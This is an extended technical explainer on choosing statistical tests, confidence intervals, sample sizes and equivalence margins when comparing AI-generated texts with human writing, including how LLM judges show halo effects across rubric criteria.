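The Wilcoxon signed-rank test usually drops differences of zero, then ranks the rest by size, ignoring their signs. In the clarity data, the twelve differences of one point share ranks 1 to 12, so each gets the average rank of 6.5, and the three differences of two points each get 14. The positive ranks add up to 94 and the negative ones to 26. If the signs were random, each total would average 60. Counting every possible arrangement of signs gives p = 0.051.

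When there are ties, many programs use a normal approximation, which gives p = 0.040 here. Another method ranks the zeros before dropping them and gives an exact p of 0.063. The Wilcoxon p-value for these 20 numbers can therefore fall on either side of 0.05 depending on the software's settings, so authors should report those settings.

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero. If we can assume symmetry, the test concerns their centre, which is both the mean and the median. If not, it's sensitive to the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, which is also 0.5 for the clarity data. Ranking makes the test resistant to outliers, so the truncated human text, with its difference of +8, would leave the exact p at 0.051.

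But the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, like the t-test, assumes that ordinal scores are equally spaced. It subtracts scores before ranking the differences, so it treats a step from 6 to 7 as equal to one from 9 to 10. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction and counted 527 tests on ordinal data, excluding regression models and unspecified tests. Of these, 319 assumed equal spacing, including 61 signed-rank tests that researchers may have chosen to avoid that assumption.

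The sign test uses only the order of the two scores on each prompt. It counts the prompts on which A scored higher (11 here) and lower (4 here), and ignores ties. Under the null hypothesis that wins and losses are equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11–4 is p = 0.12. Changing the spacing between points on the scale can't change this result, but the test loses a good deal of power because it ignores the size of every difference.

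The sign-flip permutation test keeps the actual differences. Its null hypothesis is that the two sources are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels "A" and "human" on any prompt would not change the distribution of scores. Each difference would then be equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The test recalculates the average under all 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of signs, and 6.3% of them give an average at least 0.5 from zero. Chandrahas's library uses every pattern for up to 12 items and a random sample of patterns for larger sets.

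With so many tied values, the average can only change in steps of 0.1. The next possible average, 0.6, has p = 0.021, and no p-value between this and the previous one can occur. A 5% threshold therefore works like a 2.1% threshold for these data.

A second example shows how far the tests can disagree. Suppose A scores one point higher than the human text on 18 of 20 prompts, but misreads the other two and scores nine points lower on each. The average difference is zero.

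| Test | Null hypothesis | p for the clarity data | p for 18 small wins and 2 large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The average difference is zero | 0.038 | 1.00 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | The sources are exchangeable on every prompt | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric around zero | 0.051 | 0.008 |
| Sign test | Wins and losses are equally likely | 0.12 | 0.0004 |

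All the results in the last column are correct. A usually scores higher than the human text, but its average is no higher. Someone choosing a writer for a single routine prompt might care that A usually scores higher, while someone responsible for every text will care about its two very low scores.

In the clarity column, only the t-test gives a p-value below 0.05. An evaluator who ran all four tests and reported the most favourable result would have a false-positive rate above 5%, so evaluators should choose the test before looking at the scores.

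### When does McNemar's test replace them?

Some criteria are pass/fail, such as whether a text cites at least one source. For these, McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which one text passes and the other fails. Its null hypothesis is that, on these prompts, A's text and the human text are equally likely to be the one that passes. This is equivalent to A's texts and the human texts having equal pass rates across all prompts.

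Suppose both texts pass on 10 prompts, both fail on 2, only A's text passes on 7, and only the human text passes on 1. A's pass rate is 85% and the human rate is 55%. Under the null hypothesis, the eight disagreements are like eight fair coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 7–1 has p = 0.070. This exact test is the sign test applied to scores of 0 and 1. For larger numbers of disagreements, a common approximation compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. Chandrahas switches to a version of this approximation with a small correction at 25 disagreements.

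The exact test is conservative because few p-values are possible. The mid-p version compensates by counting only half the probability of the observed split, plus the full probability of more extreme splits. In the example, this gives p = 0.039. Unlike the exact test, the mid-p version isn't guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, but it usually does.

Using Wilcoxon's signed-rank test on paired pass/fail data does little harm, because every non-zero difference has the same size and so the same rank, which makes the test practically equivalent to McNemar's. *CARE* (Astrin, Segal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to suggest replies for counsellors on a crisis chat line. It uses signed-rank tests for all its measures, including whether a suggestion followed the same support strategy as the counsellor's real reply. A bigger problem is that the 3,097 Hebrew test replies come from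 only 200 chat sessions. Replies from one conversation aren't independent, so the reported p-values of 10⁻¹⁹ and below probably overstate the evidence.

### How do the tests compare in simulations?

Arawjo's September 2026 paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that selects a statistical method to suit the user's data. To choose the package's defaults, Arawjo simulated many evaluations with a known answer and counted how often each test gave the right one.

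For scores from 1 to 5, the simulation used 13 distribution shapes, most made by rounding numbers drawn from a normal curve. Some shapes had scores clustered at the bottom or top of the scale, and others had scores split between the two ends. Arawjo also varied how closely the two sources' scores agreed on the same item. The true difference was zero, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, and the simulation ran each combination 300 times. The paper lists false-positive rates for 20, 30, 50, 75 and 100 items.

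| Test, on 1-to-5 scores | False-positive rate | False-positive rate with 20 items | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.492 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.472 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.432 |
| Sign test | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.408 |

The t-test's false-positive rate stays almost exactly at the nominal 5%, even with 20 items and awkward distributions. The rates for the permutation and sign tests fall well below 5%, probably because of ties like those in the clarity data, and these tests lose power as a result. The power figures are averages over different sample sizes and true differences, so they're useful for comparing tests but don't predict the power of any one study.

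In the worst single combination, the false-positive rate was 9.0% for the t-test and 8.7% for Wilcoxon. Each estimate comes from 300 runs, so if the true rate is 5%, the estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Among hundreds of combinations, a few would reach 9% by luck.

On these figures the t-test looks slightly better, yet evalstats uses Wilcoxon by default for numeric scores. Arawjo's reasons are that Wilcoxon is a little more conservative in small samples, where evaluations often have other weaknesses, that it makes no parametric assumptions, and that researchers in many fields already know it. Preferring the more conservative test is reasonable, though it lowers power by two percentage points. Wilcoxon doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, but they must still be symmetric to support a conclusion about their centre, and the points on the scoring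 scale must be equally spaced for subtraction to be meaningful.

The simulation can't show whether that matters, because when the true difference was zero, both sources had the same distribution of scores, which made the differences symmetric. It didn't include cases like the 18 small wins and two large losses, where the average is zero but the differences are lopsided. Arawjo also had trouble finding large benchmarks with 1-to-5 scores, so the results for that scale come entirely from synthetic data. On real benchmarks with continuous scores, the t-test again had slightly more power, 0.729 against 0.696.

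For pass/fail scores, evalstats uses the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which had a false-positive rate of 0.019 and a power of 0.332. The exact version had a false-positive rate of 0.010 and a power of 0.284. The Wilcoxon test was slightly more powerful than either, at 0.354, with a false-positive rate of 0.027. Arawjo rejected it partly because its result conflicted about three times as often with the confidence interval that the package prints beside it, and partly because users might object to a test that isn't meant for binary data.

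The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test differ little in error rates and power, so the evaluator can choose the one that matches the hypothesis. The claim is that variant A has a higher average clarity score, and of the two tests, only the paired t-test tests an average.

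## How small a sample is too small, and can it show parity with human writing?

Small samples cause two problems. A test's stated error rate may be wrong, so that a "95%" interval contains the true difference only 80% of the time. Or the error rate may be right, but the test misses too many real differences to be useful. The paired t-test on 20 clarity scores mostly has the second problem. Its false-positive rate is close to 5%, but it misses a true half-point advantage 44% of the time. A better formula can often correct a wrong error rate, but raising low power usually requires more prompts.

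### Are the intervals accurate below 100 prompts?

Miller recommends a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages tend towards a normal curve. Some evaluators instead use the bootstrap. They draw new samples of the same size from their scores, with replacement, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the resampled averages. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions.

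Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals based on the central limit theorem and the bootstrap on simulated pass/fail results. They drew true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, generated sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 results, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results, the 95% interval based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap was also poorly calibrated.

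The formula clearly fails when every text passes. If all 20 of variant A's texts cite a source, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 texts are enough to know the pass rate exactly. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, calculates the standard error from each candidate pass rate instead of the observed one, and keeps the rates that fit the data. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

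Switching to the t-distribution doesn't solve this. Its intervals are exact when the scores are normally distributed, because the sample's average and standard deviation then vary independently. With pass/fail scores, a lucky run of passes both raises the average and shrinks the standard deviation. When Bowyer and colleagues tried t-intervals for the difference between two models' pass rates, coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

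Rubric scores are much better behaved. Arawjo's simulations include both kinds of data, and the smallest samples have 15 items:

| Quantity estimated from 15 items | 95% t-interval | Bootstrap | Default in evalstats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of one source | 72.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% (Wilson) |
| Average of one source's 1-to-5 scores | 94.5% | 92.1% | 96.1% (t-interval on a transformed scale) |
| Average paired difference in 1-to-5 scores | 94.2% | 91.3% | 95.3% (a Bayesian interval) |
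| Paired difference in pass rates | Not tested | 62.9% | 99.2% (Bonett-Price) |

The percentages show how often each interval contained the true value. The third row is closest to the running example, and there the t-interval contained the true value almost as often as it should. The bootstrap interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the sample as the whole population and doesn't account for the standard deviation being an estimate. With 20 typical difference scores, it is about 9% narrower than the t-interval. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, although one smoothed version reached 95% coverage on rating scales.

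The t-interval does well on average across the simulated conditions but poorly in some of them. In the worst condition for paired 1-to-5 scores, it contained the true difference only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for the Bayesian default. The most likely cause is that nearly all the scores were tied, which is the ceiling problem again. An evaluator whose difference scores are mostly zeros therefore shouldn't rely on the t-interval's average performance.

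The three sources disagree less than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller's advice assumes a large number of questions. Arawjo's results for pass/fail data confirm those of Bowyer and colleagues. The sources still disagree about which method to use for paired pass/fail scores. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations its coverage fell to 89.0% in the worst condition, compared with 91.7% for the Bonett-Price interval.

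In the running example, if the difference scores are normally distributed, using Miller's multiplier of 1.96 instead of the t-distribution's 2.09 lowers the coverage from 95% to 93.5%. With only five topic averages, coverage would fall to 88%.

No particular sample size makes these methods safe. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming one because it would depend on the data. Arawjo's evalstats package does not report any statistics below 15 items, partly because false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power, and partly because Arawjo had to set a cutoff somewhere. A study that meets this minimum may still miss a real difference. With 15 prompts, the t-test would detect a true half-point difference only 44% of the time.

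### How many prompts does a comparison need?

To plan a study, the evaluator chooses a difference δ that the test should be able to detect, a false-positive rate α and a power of 1 − β. Miller's formula then gives the number of prompts:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The second bracket is the variance of one difference score, which is 1.0 in the running example. The first depends on the error rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, the point on the standard normal curve with 2.5% above it. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, the point with 20% above it. To detect a half-point difference:

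n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.0 / 0.5² = 7.85 / 0.25 ≈ 31.4

The formula treats the standard deviation as known. Allowing for the t-distribution raises the answer to 34 prompts.

The same calculation gives the smallest difference that a study with a fixed n can detect with 80% power, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For 20 prompts, that is 0.63 points, or 0.66 using the exact t-distribution, which is about two thirds of a standard deviation. According to Kaplan, the difference has to be 1.16 times as large for 90% power and 1.29 times as large for 95%.

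The required number of prompts rises quickly if the evaluator runs many tests. The simplest correction for 20 tests divides the 5% threshold by 20, so each test needs p below 0.0025:

| True difference, in standard deviations of the difference scores | Prompts for one test | Prompts if 20 tests share the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 128 | 244 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 65 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 |

With the stricter threshold and only 20 prompts, the power to detect a half-point difference falls from 56% to about 15%.

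Miller's own example needs far more questions, 969, because it is designed to detect a difference of three percentage points when the differences have a standard deviation of about 33 points. That is only 0.09 standard deviations. Whether a comparison with human writing needs 30 prompts or 1,000 depends mainly on the smallest difference worth detecting.

Generating more model texts per prompt can reduce the number of human texts needed here. If variant A writes five texts per prompt, the variance of a difference score falls from 1.0 to 0.76, and 26 prompts are enough to detect a half-point difference. The evaluator then needs eight fewer human texts but about 100 more model texts, which is probably worthwhile.

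### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Low power also distorts significant results. With 20 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.0, an average difference must be at least 0.47 to give p below 0.05. If variant A's true advantage is 0.2, every significant result in its favour will show an advantage more than twice that size.

| True advantage | Power with 20 prompts | Average estimate among significant results favouring A |
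|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 1.00 |

The average estimate over all studies equals the true advantage, but the significant estimates tend to be too high by chance, so a reader who sees only those will overestimate the advantage. When power is high, nearly every study is significant, so this selection adds little bias.

Kaplan's study of models' safety traits probably contains a real example of selection inflating an estimate. A preliminary run measured seven traits, and one of them, self-interest, appeared to drop by about 18 percentage points after harmful training. Because Kaplan had picked this trait for its large shift, the main study used newly written questions, and the drop was 12 points. The first estimate's interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, so the two results don't conflict, though Kaplan expected some shrinkage because of how the trait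 was chosen.

An evaluator who plans a study around a pilot's result can therefore end up with too few prompts. The required number is proportional to 1/δ², so planning for a difference of 18 points when the true difference is 12 gives only 44% of the prompts needed. It's better to set δ to the smallest difference that would change a decision.

### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show parity

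Suppose variant B averages 0.2 points below the human texts for clarity, with the same standard error of 0.224. Then p is about 0.38, which doesn't show that B has matched human writers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.67 to 0.27, so the data are consistent with a true deficit of half a point.

If non-significance counts as parity, collecting less data also makes it easier to claim parity for a worse variant. When a variant is truly half a point worse than the human texts, cutting the study from 20 prompts to 10 raises the chance of finding "no significant difference" from 44% to 71%.

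Unlike an ordinary test for a difference, an equivalence test requires evidence of parity. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, the largest difference that would still count as parity.

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, often abbreviated to TOST. For a margin of 0.5:

1. Test the hypothesis that the variant is worse by 0.5 or more, using t = (d̄ + 0.5) / standard error.
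2. Test the hypothesis that the variant is better by 0.5 or more, using t = (d̄ − 0.5) / standard error.
3. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

The two one-sided tests give the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. Both tests must reject to show equivalence, which keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%, as *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) notes. For instance, if the variant is truly 0.5 worse, a false claim of equivalence requires the first test to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time.

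Suppose variant C averages 0.1 points above the human texts. With 19 degrees of freedom, the 90% interval extends 1.73 standard errors, or 0.39 points, either side of the average. Here are three of the variants side by side:

| Variant, with its average difference in clarity | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +0.5 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.11 to 0.89 | Yes | No |
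| B, −0.2 | −0.67 to 0.27 | −0.59 to 0.19 | No | No |
| C, +0.1 | −0.37 to 0.57 | −0.29 to 0.49 | No | Yes |

Variant C narrowly passes the equivalence test. The larger of its two p-values (0.007 and 0.045) decides the result. For variant B, the study was too small to show either a difference or equivalence. The same average and standard deviation from 32 prompts would have shown equivalence.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measured whether faster ways of running a model made its answers worse. For one method on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the average change was −0.14 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The drop is significant, but the whole interval lies within 0.3 points of zero, the margin Kaplan had set in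 advance for differences too small to matter.

### Equivalent, or merely no worse?

Variant A fails the equivalence test because it may be better than the human baseline by more than the margin. That shouldn't count against a claim that a model writes at least as well as people. A non-inferiority test drops the second of the two one-sided tests and checks only that the variant isn't worse by more than the margin. Variants A and C pass because the lower ends of their 90% intervals are above −0.5, but variant B still fails.

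The choice between a non-inferiority test and an equivalence test can decide the result. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a non-inferiority test for whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator without reducing agreement on the panel. Its equivalence version also fails a judge that increases agreement by more than the margin. Adding this condition at the same margin cut the pass rate for the better model from 98.4% to 3.0%. The margin had been calibrated for the one-sided test and evidently can't be reused unchanged for the equivalence test.

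Showing non-inferiority also takes less data than showing equivalence. If a variant is truly equal to the human texts, 20 prompts give a 70% chance of showing non-inferiority within half a point, but only a 39% chance of showing equivalence. To reach 80%, the evaluator needs 27 prompts for non-inferiority and 36 for equivalence. If the variant is instead a quarter of a point worse, still well inside the margin, either test needs about 100 prompts to reach 80%.

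### Where does the margin come from?

No statistical formula can determine how much worse a text may be before people should care. The best justification for a chosen limit would be evidence about readers, such as the smallest score difference at which they prefer one text, but few evaluations have this evidence.

Before the run, Kaplan chose 0.3 points as the smallest difference of practical interest. This matched the resolution of the pilot experiments and was smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable in them. The second reason is more relevant to a claim about quality, though it relies on the judge's assessment rather than readers'.

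*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases its margin on the natural variation among human annotators, arguing that people already tolerate differences of that size. In the running example, scores for different human texts on the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the same reasoning could support the margin of 0.5. This standard is generous, because one text can easily score half a point below another by chance, but a variant that averages half a point lower has a consistent shortfall. If the differences follow a normal curve, the variant would outscore the human text on about 31% of prompts, compared with 50% if the two were equal. This approach also makes parity easier to show when the humans are less consistent, which seems backwards if the inconsistency comes from careless work.

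The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the scores, whatever the reason for choosing it. Otherwise, they could make variant B "equivalent" by setting a margin of 0.6. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) state in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that they chose their margin afterwards. They compared the accuracy of AI judges with that of a cheaper kind of classifier. For one classifier, 8 of 27 comparisons showed a significant difference, 8 showed parity within five percentage points, and 11 were inconclusive. Under the usual practice, all 19 comparisons without a significant difference might have been counted as parity.

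Rao and Callison-Burch also list the smallest margin that each comparison would support, which lets readers apply their own standard. Kaplan's safety study similarly reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the running example, this would be 0.89 for variant A, 0.59 for B and 0.49 for C. These numbers are worth reporting even when the evaluator fixed a margin in advance.

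### What happened in evaluations that used equivalence tests?

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used an equivalence test to check that altered texts were still as good as the originals. Three people rated each of 250 pairs on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. Ordinary t-tests found no significant difference on any of four dimensions for either of two kinds of alteration, but the paper points out that this isn't evidence of equivalence. It then tested for equivalence within a margin of 0.30 points, set in advance, and all eight results passed. The conclusion is fairly secure because there were 250 pairs and the averages were within 0.06 of the midpoint.

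Sometimes a sample is too small to justify running an equivalence test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested for equivalence within two percentage points on 1,037 practice questions for the US law school admission test. The official exam had only 77 questions, where a single answer changes the score by 1.3 points. A two-point margin was too narrow for that sample, so the paper reported only significance tests for the official exam.

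*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used a design closer to the running example. It compared model-written exam questions with existing ones from the SAT, a US college admission test. Two AI judges scored all the questions against a rubric, and the paper applied equivalence tests both to matched questions and to the full sets. The judges were the same models that had written the new questions, and an equivalence test on their scores would not reveal any bias towards their own work.

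In Kaplan's study of faster models, the full sample supported a claim of parity, but some of its subsets did not. Over all 220 prompts, a model compressed to 4-bit precision differed from the original by only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.12. That is good evidence of equivalence within 0.3 points. But the prompts covered five domains, with 40 to 60 prompts in each. All five average differences were within 0.3 of zero, but the result was undetermined for two domains, Chinese prose and difficult mathematics and programming problems, because their intervals extended beyond that range. Kaplan still concludes that the compressed model is indistinguishable from the original at 0.3 points in every domain.

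This test showed equivalence in only one of the five domains even when it compared the original model with itself. Kaplan had sampled the model's answers twice, so the true difference was zero. The one domain was arithmetic, where the judge had given every original answer the top score.

A judge that gives everything full marks will make any two sources look equivalent, so a parity claim also needs evidence that the judge can detect a real difference. Kaplan included two versions of the model that earlier tests had shown to be worse, and the judge scored them 1.07 and 1.67 points lower on average. An evaluator comparing models with people could damage some human texts, for example by shuffling their paragraphs, and check that their scores fall.

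### Parity on every criterion

To claim that variant C matches the human texts on all five criteria, the evaluator needs C to pass five equivalence tests, each at the 5% level, with no correction for the number of tests. If C falls outside the margin on any criterion, the evaluator can make the claim only if C wrongly passes that criterion's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring C to pass the other four tests as well can't raise that chance. Two one-sided tests need no correction for the same reason.

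Requiring all five criteria to pass reduces power. With 36 prompts and a variant that truly equals the human texts, each test has an 80% chance of passing. The chance that all five pass ranges from 33% (0.8⁵) if the criteria are independent to 80% if they are perfectly correlated, and real criteria fall somewhere in between. The evaluator would need about 56 prompts to raise the overall chance to 80% even with independent criteria.

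The evaluator can skip the correction for multiple tests only when every test has to pass. If the evaluator tests all five criteria and claims parity on whichever ones succeed, each test adds another chance of a false claim, so the correction is needed. It is also needed if the evaluator tests four variants and announces that one of them has matched human writers.

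## Why do rubric criteria move together, and should they be averaged?

The number of prompts needed to show parity on all five criteria depends on how closely the criteria correlate. They usually correlate strongly.

Rubric criteria move together partly because texts that are good in one way are often good in others. A writer who checks the facts probably also revises the sentences. Criteria also overlap in meaning, since it's hard to call a text clear if its structure is confusing. The wording of a rubric can add to this overlap. For example, in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used a rubric with instructions to expect short answers to score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

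The third reason is the halo effect, in which an overall impression of the text affects every score. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, give an example in which Llama 3.3 70B was asked to rate only the relevance of a news summary, but its reasoning also described the summary as disjointed and lacking narrative flow.

Of the reasons criteria move together, only the halo effect is an error by the judge. If variant A's texts are both clearer and better structured than the human ones, both scores should rise. With a halo effect, a judge that likes A's style may also give A a higher accuracy score, even if A is no more accurate. Human raters may make the same error. In HelpSteer2, a public set of AI replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch found a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness.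 The correlation could come from a halo effect or from incorrect replies being unhelpful.

### Which correlation?

The correlation between two criteria depends on whether you correlate the scores of individual texts or the average scores of models. Suppose ten models write texts for the same 500 prompts. Within each model's texts, clarity and structure scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.3. The models' true averages on each criterion also have a standard deviation of 1, and a model that averages one point higher than another on clarity also averages one point higher on structure.

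| What we correlate | Correlation between clarity and structure |
|---|---|
| The texts of one model | 0.30 |
| The texts of all ten models together | 0.65 |
| The ten models' averages | Above 0.99 |

The second figure is (0.3 + 1)/(1 + 1), because the gaps between models add 1 to both the covariance and the variances. Averaging over 500 prompts then removes nearly all the variation within each model, leaving only the gaps between models. These gaps are the same on both criteria, so the correlation is higher in the third row than in the first even though the judge is no worse.

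A paired comparison needs a fourth correlation, the one across difference scores. The covariance of A's clarity difference and A's structure difference is:

cov(A clarity, A structure) + cov(human clarity, human structure) − cov(A clarity, human structure) − cov(human clarity, A structure)

In the running example, each score and each difference score has a variance of 1, so covariances and correlations are equal. Suppose clarity and structure correlate at 0.6 within each source. If A's clarity correlates at 0.4 with the human text's structure, and A's structure correlates at 0.4 with the human text's clarity, the difference scores correlate at 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4. If those cross-correlations are only 0.2, the difference scores correlate at 0.8. Subtraction can therefore weaken or strengthen the correlation, and we can't determine which from the correlation across texts within each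 source alone.

A paired test on several criteria treats each prompt's difference vector as one observation. It estimates chance variation from how the 20 vectors vary around their average, so it uses only the correlations between criteria in these differences. The result doesn't depend on whether some prompts are harder for everyone or some other model is better at everything.

Similar confusion can arise when researchers check a judge against reference labels. Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the labels over a 5,000-prompt benchmark. When the judge was used to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help with choosing between responses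 to the same prompt.

### The correlations above 0.93 on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues report some of the highest correlations between criteria, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer. Four judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on a five-level scale from much worse to much better than the baseline, and gave an overall verdict in the same response. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges barely distinguish the criteria.

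The paper doesn't specify whether these correlations are across individual judgments or across models' average scores. The difference matters because the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022, to GPT-4. With models this unequal, average scores on different criteria would correlate strongly even if the judge were perfect.

Other results in the paper are better explained by averaging than by a single overall impression. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the five criterion scores explained only about 10% of the variance in its overall verdicts, which would be odd if a single impression drove all its individual ratings. For GPT-4o-mini, a linear formula explained 70% of the variance in individual verdicts but 99.8% after conversion to Elo ratings, which condense all of a model's results into one number. Plain averaging would probably have hidden uncertainty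 in much the same way, although Feuer and colleagues blame the Elo method.

None of this settles whether 0.93 describes individual judgments, so an evaluator shouldn't take it as the likely correlation between difference scores. If it does, it is quite relevant, because each rating already compares two answers to the same query.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate some criteria separately. The absolute scores changed a lot, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that joint scoring didn't cause the problem. I don't think that follows, because GPT-4 would still rank above OPT-125M on every criterion even if separate scoring had completely removed the halo effect.

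### Separating halo from quality

A raw correlation between criteria can't prove halo, because if writers' clarity and structure really correlated at 0.6, a perfect judge's scores would too. To detect halo, researchers need some estimate of how good each text is, so that they can check whether the scores still correlate after accounting for quality.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how strongly rubric criteria correlate in a pre-registered audit of 12 AI judges. The judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its five official criteria. Each judge scored every essay three times, giving all five scores in one call each time. The average raw correlation between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges. For the human scores it was 0.64, in the middle of that range.

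The audit then fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. Suppose the model predicts 120 points on each of two criteria and the judge gives 160 on both. The residuals, the actual scores minus the predicted ones, are both +40. If a judge's residuals tend to rise and fall together, the judge is probably scoring from a general impression. The average correlation between residuals, which Sunkavalli calls residual halo, was 0.264 across the 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

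The planned comparison was with trained human raters of American school essays, whose residual halo averaged 0.148. The gap only just exceeded the margin of 0.10 set in advance, and the essays, languages and rubrics all differed. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same American essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores:

| Essay set | AI judges, median | AI judges, range | The two human raters |
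|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result. Sunkavalli treats the second comparison as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved, partly because the check came after the first result was known.

The human raters' figures also changed, from between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only human scores to between 0.36 and 0.59 when it included the AI judges. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores, and the AI judges far outnumbered the two humans. If a human rater liked an essay more than the AI judges did, the disagreement would show up on every criterion and count as halo, but an impression that all the AI judges shared would count as quality. The second comparison may therefore be biased in the judges' favour.

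Li and Chaturvedi use human scores as the reference instead. To test whether other criteria influence a judge's relevance scores, they take texts with the same human score for relevance and split them in half. The first half contains the texts whose human scores on the other criteria are closer to the relevance score, and the second contains the rest. A judge that assesses relevance alone should agree with people equally well in both halves, but a judge with a halo problem will agree less well in the second.

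Every judge tested did significantly worse on at least some criteria. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the correlation with human scores differed between the halves by an average of 0.15 across four datasets. The same check was run on a method that splits a summary into separate claims and compares each with the source, which leaves little room for a general impression. Its correlations differed by only 0.05 to 0.06, which was not significant. These results are better evidence of halo than a high raw correlation, though they rely on the human scores being free of halo.

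### Does scoring each criterion in a separate call help?

In Sunkavalli's audit, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the median residual halo, from 0.31 to 0.16. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays this way, and the halo fell for five of them.

The judges in Li and Chaturvedi's main experiments scored one criterion at a time, so separate calls don't remove the problem. When three of them scored all criteria together, the average gap rose from 0.164 to 0.205 for Qwen3-32B, rose slightly for Llama 3.3 70B and fell slightly for Gemma 3 27B. Telling the judges to ignore the other criteria made no consistent difference. Deleting irrelevant remarks from a judge's reasoning before it gave its score reduced the gap for all three. These judges reasoned before scoring, while Sunkavalli's could output little more than the scores. This may be why separate calls helped Sunkavalli's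 judges more.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call also changes the scores. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared joint and separate verdicts on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with pass/fail criteria. For Qwen3-32B, 89% of individual verdicts matched, but the full set of verdicts matched on only 36% of conversations, since each conversation has up to ten criteria and a single changed verdict counts as a mismatch. On another dataset with three criteria scored from 1 to 5, 70% of individual scores matched. Repeated runs in the same mode agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference.

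It's less clear that separate scores are more accurate. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 judges choose between pairs of responses on five criteria. Judging each criterion in a separate call barely changed average agreement with human preferences when the judges gave only verdicts, but lowered it for every judge when they also wrote a rationale. Rao and Callison-Burch had their AI judges score the criteria both separately and together, and reached the same main conclusions.

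Scoring criteria in separate calls costs less than the number of calls suggests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as joint ones for the OpenAI and Google judges. *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (Burleigh, 2025) found that six parallel calls took 38% less time than one joint call but used more than three times as many input tokens.

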